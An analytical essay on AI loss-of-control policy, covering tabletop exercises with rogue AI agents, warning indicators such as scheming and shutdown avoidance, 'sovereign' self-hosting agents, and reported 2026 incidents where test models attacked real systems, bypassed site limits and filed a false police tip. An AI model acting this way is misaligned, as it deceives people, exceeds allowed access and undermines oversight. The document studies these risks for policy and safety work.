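Each run was a tabletop exercise, a two-hour discussion in which participants played the National Security Council's principals, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A RAND facilitator played the national security advisor. Participants had to interpret events, discuss options from their imaginary staffs and recommend a response. RAND set the story 12 to 18 months in the future and told participants to assume that technology and world politics had changed little by then.

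| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Only 17 of the 50 participants took part as current or former officials, and 11 of those 17 were in the last run. The third run had one person from government and eleven analysts.

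In the first turn, a cyberattack hits self-driving cars, drones, robots, and the controls of water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks come in from around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. Every group discussed whether China was involved, because their other choices depended on the answer.

| Suspected culprit | Response participants favored | What they wanted from China |
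|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to block Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | To deter or defeat it |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Membership in the coalition |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly, before the agent spreads | Immediate, close cooperation |

Participants thought it would be very difficult to mobilize against China near Taiwan while working closely with it against a runaway AI. In the invented January blackout, officials who blamed the wrong culprit might have retaliated against an innocent country. If they made the same mistake with a runaway AI, they would also lose the partner they most needed. Uncertainty made this mistake more likely, since participants said not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them toward aggressive responses.

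They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening cyber defenses for infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles. All four groups wanted to shut down vulnerable machines but doubted that the government could do it on a large scale. They did not know what to unplug first, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors.

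In the second turn, a week later, investigators confirm that AI agents carried out the attack by themselves. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their motives.

Every group now wanted to counterattack. Participants suggested measures ranging from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics across an area. They asked for rules of engagement, backup systems for finance, food and health care, and an analysis of the agents' "psychology". One group realized that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks it would need to coordinate a response. Two groups argued over the public's role. Some participants thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared they would destroy equipment needed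 for the recovery. All the groups considered cooperation with China vital and wanted a private channel for it set up before any such crisis.

The participants adapted when the culprit changed, going from considering a confrontation with China to asking for its help. Thinking in terms of security did not stop them from recognizing a danger that no state had caused, but they treated the AI much like a new kind of enemy. That was partly reasonable, because the agents in this scenario were attacking.

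Participants paid less attention to what had caused the agents' behavior. They wanted to identify the agents' owner, capture copies of the model and study them quickly, perhaps with help from AI companies. Yet none of the seven main capabilities and five plans that Smith and colleagues drew from the discussions concerns how developers train their models. In every run, at least some participants wanted a plan for continuing AI development during the crisis, so that the country would have AI for cyber defense. Continuing could be the right decision, but if a flaw in training had produced the rogue agents, the defensive systems might have the same flaw.

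### What four discussions can show

RAND did not design the exercise to measure the effect of a security frame. All the groups faced the same events in the same order, with only small changes between runs. No group knew from the start that an AI had acted alone, and none consisted of machine learning engineers or reactor inspectors. The results therefore cannot show whether participants' recommendations came from their background in security, the initial mystery or the violence of the scenario.

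RAND also did not score the decisions or estimate how many lives each would have saved. Notetakers recorded the discussions, and RAND analysts then judged which points had mattered most. RAND chose participants partly for their interest in AI and partly on the advice of its own AI experts, so officials who had never thought about the subject might respond quite differently.

Participants' concern with attribution is the least surprising finding, because the scenario hid the culprit and invited them to discuss who was responsible. Smith and colleagues call their results an "initial view" and suggest giving future groups a way to identify the attacker quickly. A stronger test would tell a randomly chosen half of the groups in the first turn that an AI had acted alone, then count how many in each half prepared for a conflict with China.

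The discussions are better evidence of gaps in preparation, which can be shown without a comparison group. Several participants had held very senior posts, but they could not say which systems the government was able to shut down or how it would reach the companies that ran them.

### Exercises with someone to blame

The other exercises in the series give participants human rivals. Cyber Surprise concerns a Chinese capability. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario in which American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within a year. An American company then announces that it has AGI and asks for government support. Over six runs, participants who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or counter China's, while those who worried most about safety were willing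 to give up some advantage for an understanding with China.

In the Viral Uplift scenario, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The AI works properly and does what people ask, but people fail to contain the result. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of the exercise with 119 participants, more than twice as many as in Robot Insurgency. RAND presents the exercise as being about misuse, and participants debated deterrence and whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the groups likely to abuse them.

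Their highest priority, however, was better surveillance for new diseases, which helps whether a virus escaped or someone released it. Officials have nothing comparable for misaligned AI. Doctors can detect a virus in their patients without help from the laboratory that made it, but a government usually needs the developer's records to learn why a model acted as it did.

In 2026, RAND Europe, the Canadian research institute Mila and the British government's AI Security Institute ran the same kind of exercise in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes one session in each country, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals carry out cyberattacks using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the government has publicly backed and funded. In the second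 turn, a competing model appears with the same abilities and few safeguards. Anyone can download its weights, so the government can no longer solve the problem by pressuring one company.

Although the attackers in the scenario were criminals, many of the same problems would arise with a misaligned model. Officials spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis. They could not reliably judge the model's risks and depended on assessments from its developer, which had reasons to play those risks down. Acting against the developer also meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong product. Participants wanted better independent testing and agreed thresholds for an emergency, both of which would be useful with or without an adversary.

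### Detection, escalation and containment

Some defense research institutions have gone beyond exercises and planned for a loss of control. Somani and colleagues at RAND Europe looked for weak points at three stages of such an emergency.

The first is detection. Governments and developers do not agree on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs to look for. Most evidence comes from developers' own tests, outsiders do little to check it, and a model may behave differently outside those tests. The second is escalation, because no clear threshold determines when an incident becomes an emergency. The third is containment. Firewalls and malware detection are necessary but may fail if an AI system has gained control of large resources before anyone notices.

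Their remedies include a shared definition, better benchmarks, tracking of computing power, regular drills and protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. They also ask governments to consider making incident reports mandatory. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues also published in 2025, from the safety laboratory Apollo Research, distinguishes degrees of loss of control. That distinction helps with escalation because officials could respond to a limited failure without deciding whether a catastrophe had begun.

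The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank in the United States, turned to a method that intelligence agencies use to anticipate attacks. Analysts using "indications and warning" decide beforehand which developments would signal a threat, then watch for evidence of them. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, call a possible warning sign an indicator and a documented case of it an indication. They list seven indicators:

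- scheming, or covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned
- manipulating vulnerable users or operators
- deceiving people
- acting to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement
- acquiring resources without permission
- competently pursuing a wrong goal that had produced good results in training
- gradually losing alignment during use

They found evidence for all seven in experiments, academic research or deployed products. They then proposed a scale for judging how serious the combined evidence was.

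| Level | What observers would see |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or use |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in deployed systems, or several studies pointing to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents with a consistent pattern across deployed systems |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, or measurable harm |
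| 5 | Controls and corrections no longer work, and harm is large-scale |

Steven Kelly, who co-wrote the paper, is a retired FBI agent who worked on the National Security Council staff. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), he argues that loss of control is a national security problem whichever country builds the system, because it threatens people's ability to govern themselves. "This isn't about one country gaining advantage over another," he says. His argument shows that a security frame does not have to include an adversary, though most do.

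The scale would give officials a common language, but its boundaries are uncertain. Ritika Verma, another co-author, says in the Institute for Security and Technology interview that the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the problem. The written criteria for level 4 cover the number of incidents, concealment and harm, but not reversibility. A company could easily reverse a single harmful incident, so an official would need to know which test to apply before deciding whether to intervene.

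A deeper problem is that the method was developed to detect military preparations. An army preparing to invade has to move troops and fuel, which are hard to hide from satellites, but a scheming model might make no visible preparations. If it recognized tests and behaved well in them, its deception could keep the warning level low, even though the scale is meant to detect such deception. A low level could therefore mean either that the models are safe or that the tests are poor.

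### Agents that keep themselves running

In late 2026 CNAS's *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control* took up a more extreme possibility. Ben Hayum wrote it with Janet Egan and Caleb Withers. *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a jokey but informative blog post by an AI agent, includes several of its definitions and recommendations.

According to Hermes, the CNAS team distinguishes two kinds of agent that operate outside human control. A persistent agent pursues a fixed goal that it could complete. A sovereign agent pursues its own survival indefinitely and can change its goals. To reach minimal sovereignty, an agent must be able to keep itself hosted on computers and revise its own directives. Expanded sovereignty adds five abilities: acquiring resources, multiplying across machines, coordinating with other agents, resisting shutdown and improving itself.

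An agent may stop when it finishes its task, and its owner may be able to cancel the task. But no single company or government can turn off a sovereign agent that has paid for its own computers and copied itself to several countries. The team thinks such agents are already possible or soon will be.

The recommendations that Hermes reports include testing for sovereign agents under companies' safety frameworks, mandatory incident reporting, kill switches, and test facilities with no connection to outside networks. The team also recommends that Congress make people who release sovereign agents liable for the resulting harm. It wants a joint public and private body modeled on the Conficker Working Group, which brought technology companies together in 2009 to fight a computer worm. The group is a sensible precedent for a failure without an adversary because it could block the worm's communications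 without first finding out who wrote it.

CNAS first approached the subject through ordinary computer security. Its *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (2026), sent to a federal AI center in March, described trust as the core challenge and noted that many of the security questions, such as access control, were old. By autumn, CNAS was writing about agents that might survive without human help.

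### How much do the plans say about training?

Iklé's 1958 study of nuclear accidents was mainly about preventing a detonation, whereas most of this work on AI deals with systems that are already behaving badly. Preventing misalignment would mean changing how developers train a model so that it does not acquire unintended aims.

Somani and colleagues come closest to asking for this. One of the twelve recommendations in their report's summary is that developers, outside researchers and government AI institutes should prioritize safety and alignment. This includes building safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer would have to make this case before releasing a model, so a demanding reviewer could send the model back for more training. But the summary lists this recommendation under containment and mitigation,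 next to advice on limiting damage.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues explain more about the causes. A large neural network may develop an internal process that pursues a different objective from the one its trainers intended, and that objective may persist when people try to correct it. Their paper does not cover the alignment problem in full and leaves detailed remedies to later publications. Its indicators could still help with training if a developer responded to a sign of scheming by retraining the model as well as monitoring it more closely.

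The recommendations in *Sovereign Agents* could affect training indirectly. A company that expected to pay for damage caused by its agents would have a reason to train its models more carefully, provided that a court could trace the agents to the company. Tests for sovereignty would mostly measure abilities. A well-aligned model might also be able to rent a server or revise its instructions, so these tests would provide little evidence of whether a model would choose to do so.

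Security planners have good reasons to concentrate on responding to AI failures rather than preventing them. They know more about emergencies than about machine learning, and AI companies control the training. Nobody has a method that reliably prevents misalignment, so governments need plans for failure in any case. But this focus is reasonable only if someone else is writing and enforcing rules to prevent failures.

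### From exercises to real incidents

In February 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote that there was not yet hard evidence that humans could lose control of AI. That summer, several companies disclosed that their models had attacked real computer systems during tests. CNAS (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. None of these incidents was a lasting loss of control, but they showed that a test could harm people who had no part in it.

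Anthropic's first disclosure came on July 30. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, and they were running without the safeguards of released products. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic later scanned 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner. The ratio of incidents to transcripts doesn't measure how often the models would misbehave, because most transcripts presumably gave them no opportunity to reach an outside system.

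Defense analysts responded quickly. Mehta (2026) argued in *Out of Bounds*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that an OpenAI incident involving the AI company Hugging Face had exposed deep flaws in both the companies' security and the government's oversight. Lawmakers and lawyers also debated who should pay. Johnson (2026) described proposals to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, consumer protection rules or a new law in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is an awkward fit because it mainly punishes people who break into computers knowingly or intentionally, and no person meant to do so here.

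### Claude on government websites

The next disclosure is a better test of these plans because the behavior was milder and easier to miss. On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behavior by its Claude models. The models had exploited a basic software flaw on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to U.S. federal, state or local agencies.

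In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a false tip about a homicide. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). It left the name and contact fields blank.

Anthropic said that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than those it had disclosed in July and September. It briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. It did not name the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That precaution is reasonable, but it means outsiders have to rely heavily on the company's judgment of how serious its failures were.

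The main immediate remedy was to limit what the models could access. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic had cut live web access for its internal evaluations. IANS also reported that the disclosure had prompted a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems, which likewise emphasized containment.

This was a failure of oversight, and people outside the company bore some of the consequences. It was not a full loss of control, because Anthropic could still stop its models.

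Attribution worked very differently than in Robot Insurgency. A police officer reading the false tip had no particular reason to suspect an AI, let alone a specific one. The explanation came from the company that ran the model and had access to its records. Some of RAND's participants had anticipated this, saying the government would depend on network owners for information about an AI's behavior. Faster government analysis of cyberattacks would probably have helped little. Earlier detection by the company, followed by prompt notice to the agencies, would have helped more, whatever the law required.

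The incidents are hard to place on IST's scale. They occurred during evaluations and internal use, which suggests level 1, but that level assumes controlled tests, and these models were acting on real websites. An official who counted them as incidents in deployed systems could choose level 2, or level 3 given similar failures at other companies. The summer's attacks might also meet one of the criteria for level 4, measurable harm. The scale would be more useful if it specified how to classify a test that reaches the outside world.

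The incidents also support Somani and colleagues' concern about escalation. No single false form or evaded limit looks like an emergency, so a company could treat each one as a minor bug. Together, they suggest a tendency to get around obstacles that should have made the model stop. People can see that pattern only if someone collects the small cases, which is a good argument for reporting incidents that did little harm.

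In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes a system that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The system blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. This is close to what security planners recommend, and it would limit the damage from many kinds of failure, but it can only stop behavior it recognizes. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) warned in December that companies had moved quickly to lock down their systems while their ability to detect a loss of control lagged behind the models' capabilities.

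Containing the test by disconnecting it from the internet would have protected the victims, but it would not have changed the model's tendencies. In its September assessment of the earlier attacks, Anthropic called Claude's actions misaligned but narrow in scope. The models kept to the exercises they had been given, did not hide what they had done, and sometimes tried to stop. The company thought such behavior was unlikely in ordinary use. But when it edited a transcript to make it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still attacked.

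## Do government institutes, laws and company rules cover misalignment?

If security concerns had displaced misalignment in government, official records should show institutes dropping the subject from their mandates or spending less on it, and new laws defining dangerous AI by who might misuse it. The British and American institutes are the obvious ones to check first, because both dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June.

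### Britain's institute before and after

Britain set up its institute in November 2023. The science department's founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), listed four priorities for testing:

- abilities that would help criminals, hackers or weapon makers
- effects on society, including bias, loss of privacy and damage to democracy
- weak safeguards and insecure model weights
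- loss of control, including whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself, or adapt when people tried to intervene

The paper included both safety and security in the institute's scope but limited its authority. The institute would not regulate anyone, certify a model as safe, or take responsibility for decisions to release one.

When the institute's name changed, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), told Parliament that the new name reflected "the priorities that they have always focused on". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which involve a person who means harm. He announced a new team on criminal misuse and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. He mentioned misalignment only near the end, and indirectly, by citing an international scientific report which warned that risks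 might come from the models as well as from people misusing them. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee the same day, Kyle repeated that warning and said the country must not ignore such risks. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also said that its focus had been on security "from the start", according to Fortune (2025).

These assurances were only partly accurate. The 2023 paper had listed biased outputs among the things to test, but in 2025 the government said the institute would not work on bias or free speech. Kyle said other programs in the department covered them. Critics focused mainly on this loss. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* (2025) reported fears of a turn from safety toward national security, and the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected to the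 link with the defense laboratory. The new frame, or the politics that came with it, pushed work on bias out of the institute, but work on misalignment continued.

By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute listed seven examples of its research areas, three of which concern a model's own behavior. Its alignment researchers study how reliably AI systems behave as intended, and its control researchers look for ways to oversee systems "even if they are somewhat misaligned". The third area, autonomy, covers whether models can copy themselves, manipulate people, do AI research, or evade control in other ways. In April 2025, two months after its name change, the institute published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills a model would need to replicate itself.

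The institute's largest alignment effort, the Alignment Project, also began after the change, in July 2025. It pays outside researchers to study how to make AI systems behave as intended and keep them under human control. It started with about £15 million from backers including the Canadian government's AI safety institute, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later, and by February 2026 the fund had reached about £27 million. The project is the best evidence that work on misalignment was not crowded out in Britain, since an institute that had lost interest in the problem would be unlikely to have started it. However, accepting money from Anthropic and OpenAI gives the project a stake in staying on good terms with companies whose models it studies.

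In October 2026, however, the AI Security Institute's home page featured two studies that were not about misalignment. One measured how well models with downloadable weights can carry out cyberattacks. It found that recent Chinese models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The other study examined how AI persuades people. The home page is only weak evidence of what the institute's more than 100 technical staff work on, though.

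### Money and authority in Britain

The government planned to spend £66 million on the institute in the financial year 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, according to DSIT (2025). That is a cut of about 9 percent, and more after inflation, though DSIT said the later sums were enough to maintain current operations. In October 2026, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had been involved in security incidents during testing, the government promised the institute another £120 million, twice its planned annual budget. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported both this pledge and £100 million for a new laboratory on AI and biological threats.

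These totals do not show what happened to work on misalignment, because DSIT's published plan has a single line for the whole institute. A rise in the total could go entirely to cybersecurity. To tell whether other work crowded out misalignment research, someone would need to know how much money and how many researchers went to each kind of risk each year, starting before the institute changed its name.

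In *Machinery of Government changes*, published in July 2026, the UK government moved the institute from the science department to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister. The Cabinet Office also took over the job of getting AI into public services. If the institute finds a serious flaw in a model, it may therefore report it to officials who are trying to buy that model. This is a milder version of the conflict between Sandia's safety engineers and the managers who were rushing out new bombs.

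On November 30 the institute published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by its directors, Henry de Zoete and Burnikell. They wrote that they believed, though they remained "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", and that no reliable evidence suggested these would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quoted both passages.

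Burnham told a parliamentary committee about the warning the same day. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) set out four guardrails that Britain would ask the G20 countries to accept in 2027. The first was that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. This guardrail is close to a definition of alignment and control. Burnham proposed it after a warning from a body with "security" in its name.

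A defender of the security frame could reasonably say that it got the warning heard. But Burnham was also dealing with a cyberattack on the pensions ministry that AI had apparently assisted, and the spending Burnham cited that day was mostly for defense against attackers. The £500 million in the latest budget covered testing of the most capable models as well as cyber defenses and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. These announcements don't show whether Burnham would have taken the letter as seriously in a month without a cyberattack.

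The institute has attention and money but no legal power to make companies share their models, so it still depends on their goodwill. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) pointed this out two weeks before the letter. It credited the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but warned that the institute's access was under threat. The lack of guaranteed access matters more for misalignment than for some kinds of misuse, because anyone can ask a released model for help with a virus, but finding out whether training has given a model an unwanted aim may require access to the company's records and to versions that the public never sees.

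### The American center

The Commerce Department's institute began at about the same time, inside the standards agency NIST. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before and after release.

The center's new instructions in June 2025 emphasized security, although its new name did not include the word. The Commerce Department told it to concentrate on risks that it could demonstrate, such as AI help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. The department also told it to examine foreign AI systems for backdoors and to resist what the department considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In its best-known evaluation that year, the center found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable than American ones and easier to hijack.

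On paper, this shifts the focus to adversaries much more sharply than Britain's change did, but the US government did not drop misalignment. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a research program on understanding and controlling AI systems, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA with the center as a partner. In early 2026 the center asked for advice on securing AI agents, including against harm they cause without any attacker, for example by pursuing misaligned objectives. CNAS welcomed the request and observed that organizations using agents must trust a system's judgment as well as its execution. Unlike ordinary software, an agent interprets its instructions and chooses what to do.

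So American officials were still asking about misalignment, but as a subtopic of computer security. That brings in people who know how to limit access and monitor networks more than people who study how training shapes a model's aims.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis before 2025 | Misuse, effects on society, safeguards, loss of control | Testing and standards for safe AI |
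| Emphasis after the change | Serious risks with security implications; bias dropped | National security risks, foreign models, support for American industry |
| Money | £66 million in 2025–26, then £60 million a year planned; £120 million more in October 2026 | Up to $10 million from Congress for fiscal year 2024 |
| Example of published testing | Cyber skills of downloadable models; self-replication | DeepSeek's abilities and security |
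| Work on misalignment | Its own research teams; the Alignment Project | Partner in a planned DARPA program; advice on securing agents |
| Power to compel companies | None | None; relies on voluntary agreements |

### Why two institutes are not enough

The table can't show how adopting a security frame affects work on alignment. Both governments adopted one and only Britain kept a large alignment program, but the two countries differed in too many other ways. The American change followed the election of a president who had promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and his administration considered much of AI safety an excuse for regulation. The British government had been in office since the previous July and kept most of the institute's staff and plans. Britain also started with far more money. If the American center did less on misalignment after June 2025, the administration's views could have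 caused both that and the new name.

Models could also do much more in late 2026 than in early 2025, and the incidents that summer gave every government new reasons to worry about control. An institute's work on alignment might have grown faster under its old name, but there is no way to test this.

Britain's institute frames AI as a security issue and still covers misalignment, which refutes the suggestion by some critics that a security frame leaves no room for it. This one case is not enough to estimate how much room such a frame usually leaves.

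A better comparison would use the institute's own records of every project proposal from 2024 to 2026. With access to them, researchers could check whether alignment proposals of similar quality became less likely to win support after February 2025. These records would still omit proposals that staff never wrote because they expected a refusal.

### What the laws define

Laws are clearer because they have to define what they cover. Some define the danger only by the people who might cause it, while others also include what the AI system itself does.

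In April 2024 Senator Mitt Romney and three colleagues from both parties published a framework for addressing extreme biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks from AI. They worried that a foreign adversary, terrorist or criminal could use a powerful model to cause mass harm. Their framework would have required developers to get a license before releasing the most capable models, which is more power than any government institute has over AI companies today. But examiners would have been testing whether a model could help people with weapons, and might have noticed a misaligned one only by luck.

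By the following year, lawmakers were writing directly about loss of control. Stix and colleagues found the term in California's SB 53, in a Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The three texts set very different thresholds for it.

| Text | Misuse and foreign threats | The AI system's own conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Romney framework (2024) | Biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats | Not among its four dangers |
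| SB 53 (California law, 2025) | Expert help with weapons of mass destruction; theft of model weights | Evading the control of a developer or user; serious crimes without human oversight; deceiving the developer to defeat its controls |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Weaponization by adversaries | Seven kinds of loss of control |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation | Loss of control, including through misalignment |
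| Defense authorization act for 2026 | Adversaries' progress toward AGI | Oversight of the Pentagon's own advanced AI |

SB 53 covers misalignment without using the word. Large developers must publish how they handle catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's or user's control. They must also assess the danger that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. But a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

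The law has a lower threshold for incidents that developers must report to the state. A loss of control qualifies if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer qualifies even without an injury, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke deception and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Claude's false tip to the police, which Anthropic disclosed in October 2026, would probably fall outside both rules because it injured nobody and Claude was not deceiving Anthropic.

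The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems and estimate the likelihood of various incidents, clearly covers misalignment. According to Stix and colleagues, its definition of loss of control includes a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", one that "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms", and one that pursues different goals from those its designers intended, which is nearly the definition of misalignment.

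This definition is too broad. Only the last item on its list, unpredictable behavior, has to be harmful to humanity. A customer service chatbot that offers a discount its owner has forbidden counts as out of control, because it has deviated from a human rule. An agency that applied the definition literally would have more trivial cases than it could handle.

Stix and colleagues worry about such false alarms, which can make officials skeptical of the whole subject. They therefore distinguish three degrees of loss of control. They reviewed 130 works, extracted 12 concrete scenarios, and classified each by how much harm it would do and how hard it would be to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience, but too little to meet the economic threshold that the Department of Homeland Security uses for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but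 possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. On this scale, the false police tip is a deviation, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk starts somewhere around the bounded level.

The categories do not help much in deciding what to investigate, because the same training flaw could cause a deviation in a weak model and something much worse in a strong one.

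The European code, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, is the most explicit about causes. It treats loss of control as a risk that signatories must assess and reduce, and names misalignment, deception and resistance to being changed among the possible sources. The loss need not be permanent, so a company would have to deal with a model that resisted correction for a day. The International AI Safety Report, by contrast, reserves the term "loss of control" for cases with no clear way to regain control.

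The defense authorization act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, created a Pentagon committee of senior officials to study advanced AI, including systems that might amount to AGI. The committee must follow the technology's progress, assess what adversaries are doing, and work out how the Pentagon should adopt and oversee such systems. Its mandate covers control of only the military's own systems and places no duty on the companies that train the models.

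Military vocabulary may add to the confusion. Stix and colleagues found that in Defense Department documents "loss of control" can mean that an adversary has taken control of a nuclear or autonomous weapon, that information has been stolen, or that there has been a mishap in air combat. An officer and an AI researcher could therefore agree that loss of control of a weapon is a grave danger without noticing that only the officer assumes an adversary has seized it.

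Covering loss of control is also different from covering misalignment. Stix and colleagues argue that too little is known about models' abilities and tendencies to base rules on them. They would instead restrict where people use an AI system, what it can access and what it may do without permission. A regulator could enforce these limits on a badly misaligned model without learning that it was misaligned. This is useful when nobody knows how to check a model's aims, but it doesn't change them.

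### What the company rules cover

AI companies wrote their own rules before most of these laws existed. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each require the company to add safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of ability. In late 2025, their firmest thresholds mostly concerned misuse.

| Company and version | Thresholds for misuse | Treatment of the model's own conduct |
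|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Thresholds for automating AI research; passing the first requires a case that the risks from misaligned goals are acceptable |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks | A threshold for AI self-improvement; self-replication, hiding abilities and undermining safeguards are subjects for further research |
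| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation | Levels of reasoning that might let a model undermine human control; thresholds for automating AI research |

AI research appears in all three because it bears on both kinds of danger. A thief could use a model that is good at AI research to build a dangerous one, and a misaligned model with the same skill could tamper with its successors. Anthropic made the link to misalignment explicit by asking for an argument about misaligned goals once a model could do the work of a junior researcher.

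OpenAI tracked biological weapons with defined levels and required safeguards, but it put a model's tendency to hide its abilities in a category for study, where no threshold would automatically stop a release. Security concerns may have crowded out misalignment, but the difference could also reflect how hard each risk is to test. Testers can ask a model for help with a pathogen and have a biologist grade the answer. Nobody has an equally good test for whether a model is hiding its abilities, since a model that hides them well would pass. So OpenAI might have written the same rules even if it had never spoken to a security official.

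Google DeepMind came closest to setting a threshold for the model's own conduct. It committed to assessing abilities that a model could use to "undermine human control", a phrase that Stix and colleagues quote from its framework. But this still measures what a model could do if it tried. Two models could score the same even if only one was inclined to use the ability. A rule based on ability is cautious because it requires safeguards for both models, but the company gets no credit under it for making a model better behaved.

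The same companies used RAND's security levels, or something like them, to decide how well to guard model weights, but no comparable scale for misalignment had spread through the industry. A security team can count its layers of defense against a spy. For misalignment, the British institute wrote in its letter that there was no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would work on much more capable systems. In 1968 Carl Walske ordered that nuclear weapons meet a strict numerical standard for accident safety, years before Sandia's engineers knew how to build a weapon that met it. Rules on misaligned AI are at a similar stage, but they lack a numerical target.

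### The block on Fable

Governments can also act against a particular model. In 2026 the American government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance that draws on a workshop that June, discusses how other countries reacted. It says the incident highlighted "the potential for dangerous capabilities", but it does not give the government's legal grounds or say that the model misbehaved.

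That phrase doesn't specify which problem the block addressed. Withholding a model with dangerous abilities protects people both from hackers it could help and from damage it could do by itself. But withholding ít would not protect them from a misaligned model that Anthropic's own staff were still using.

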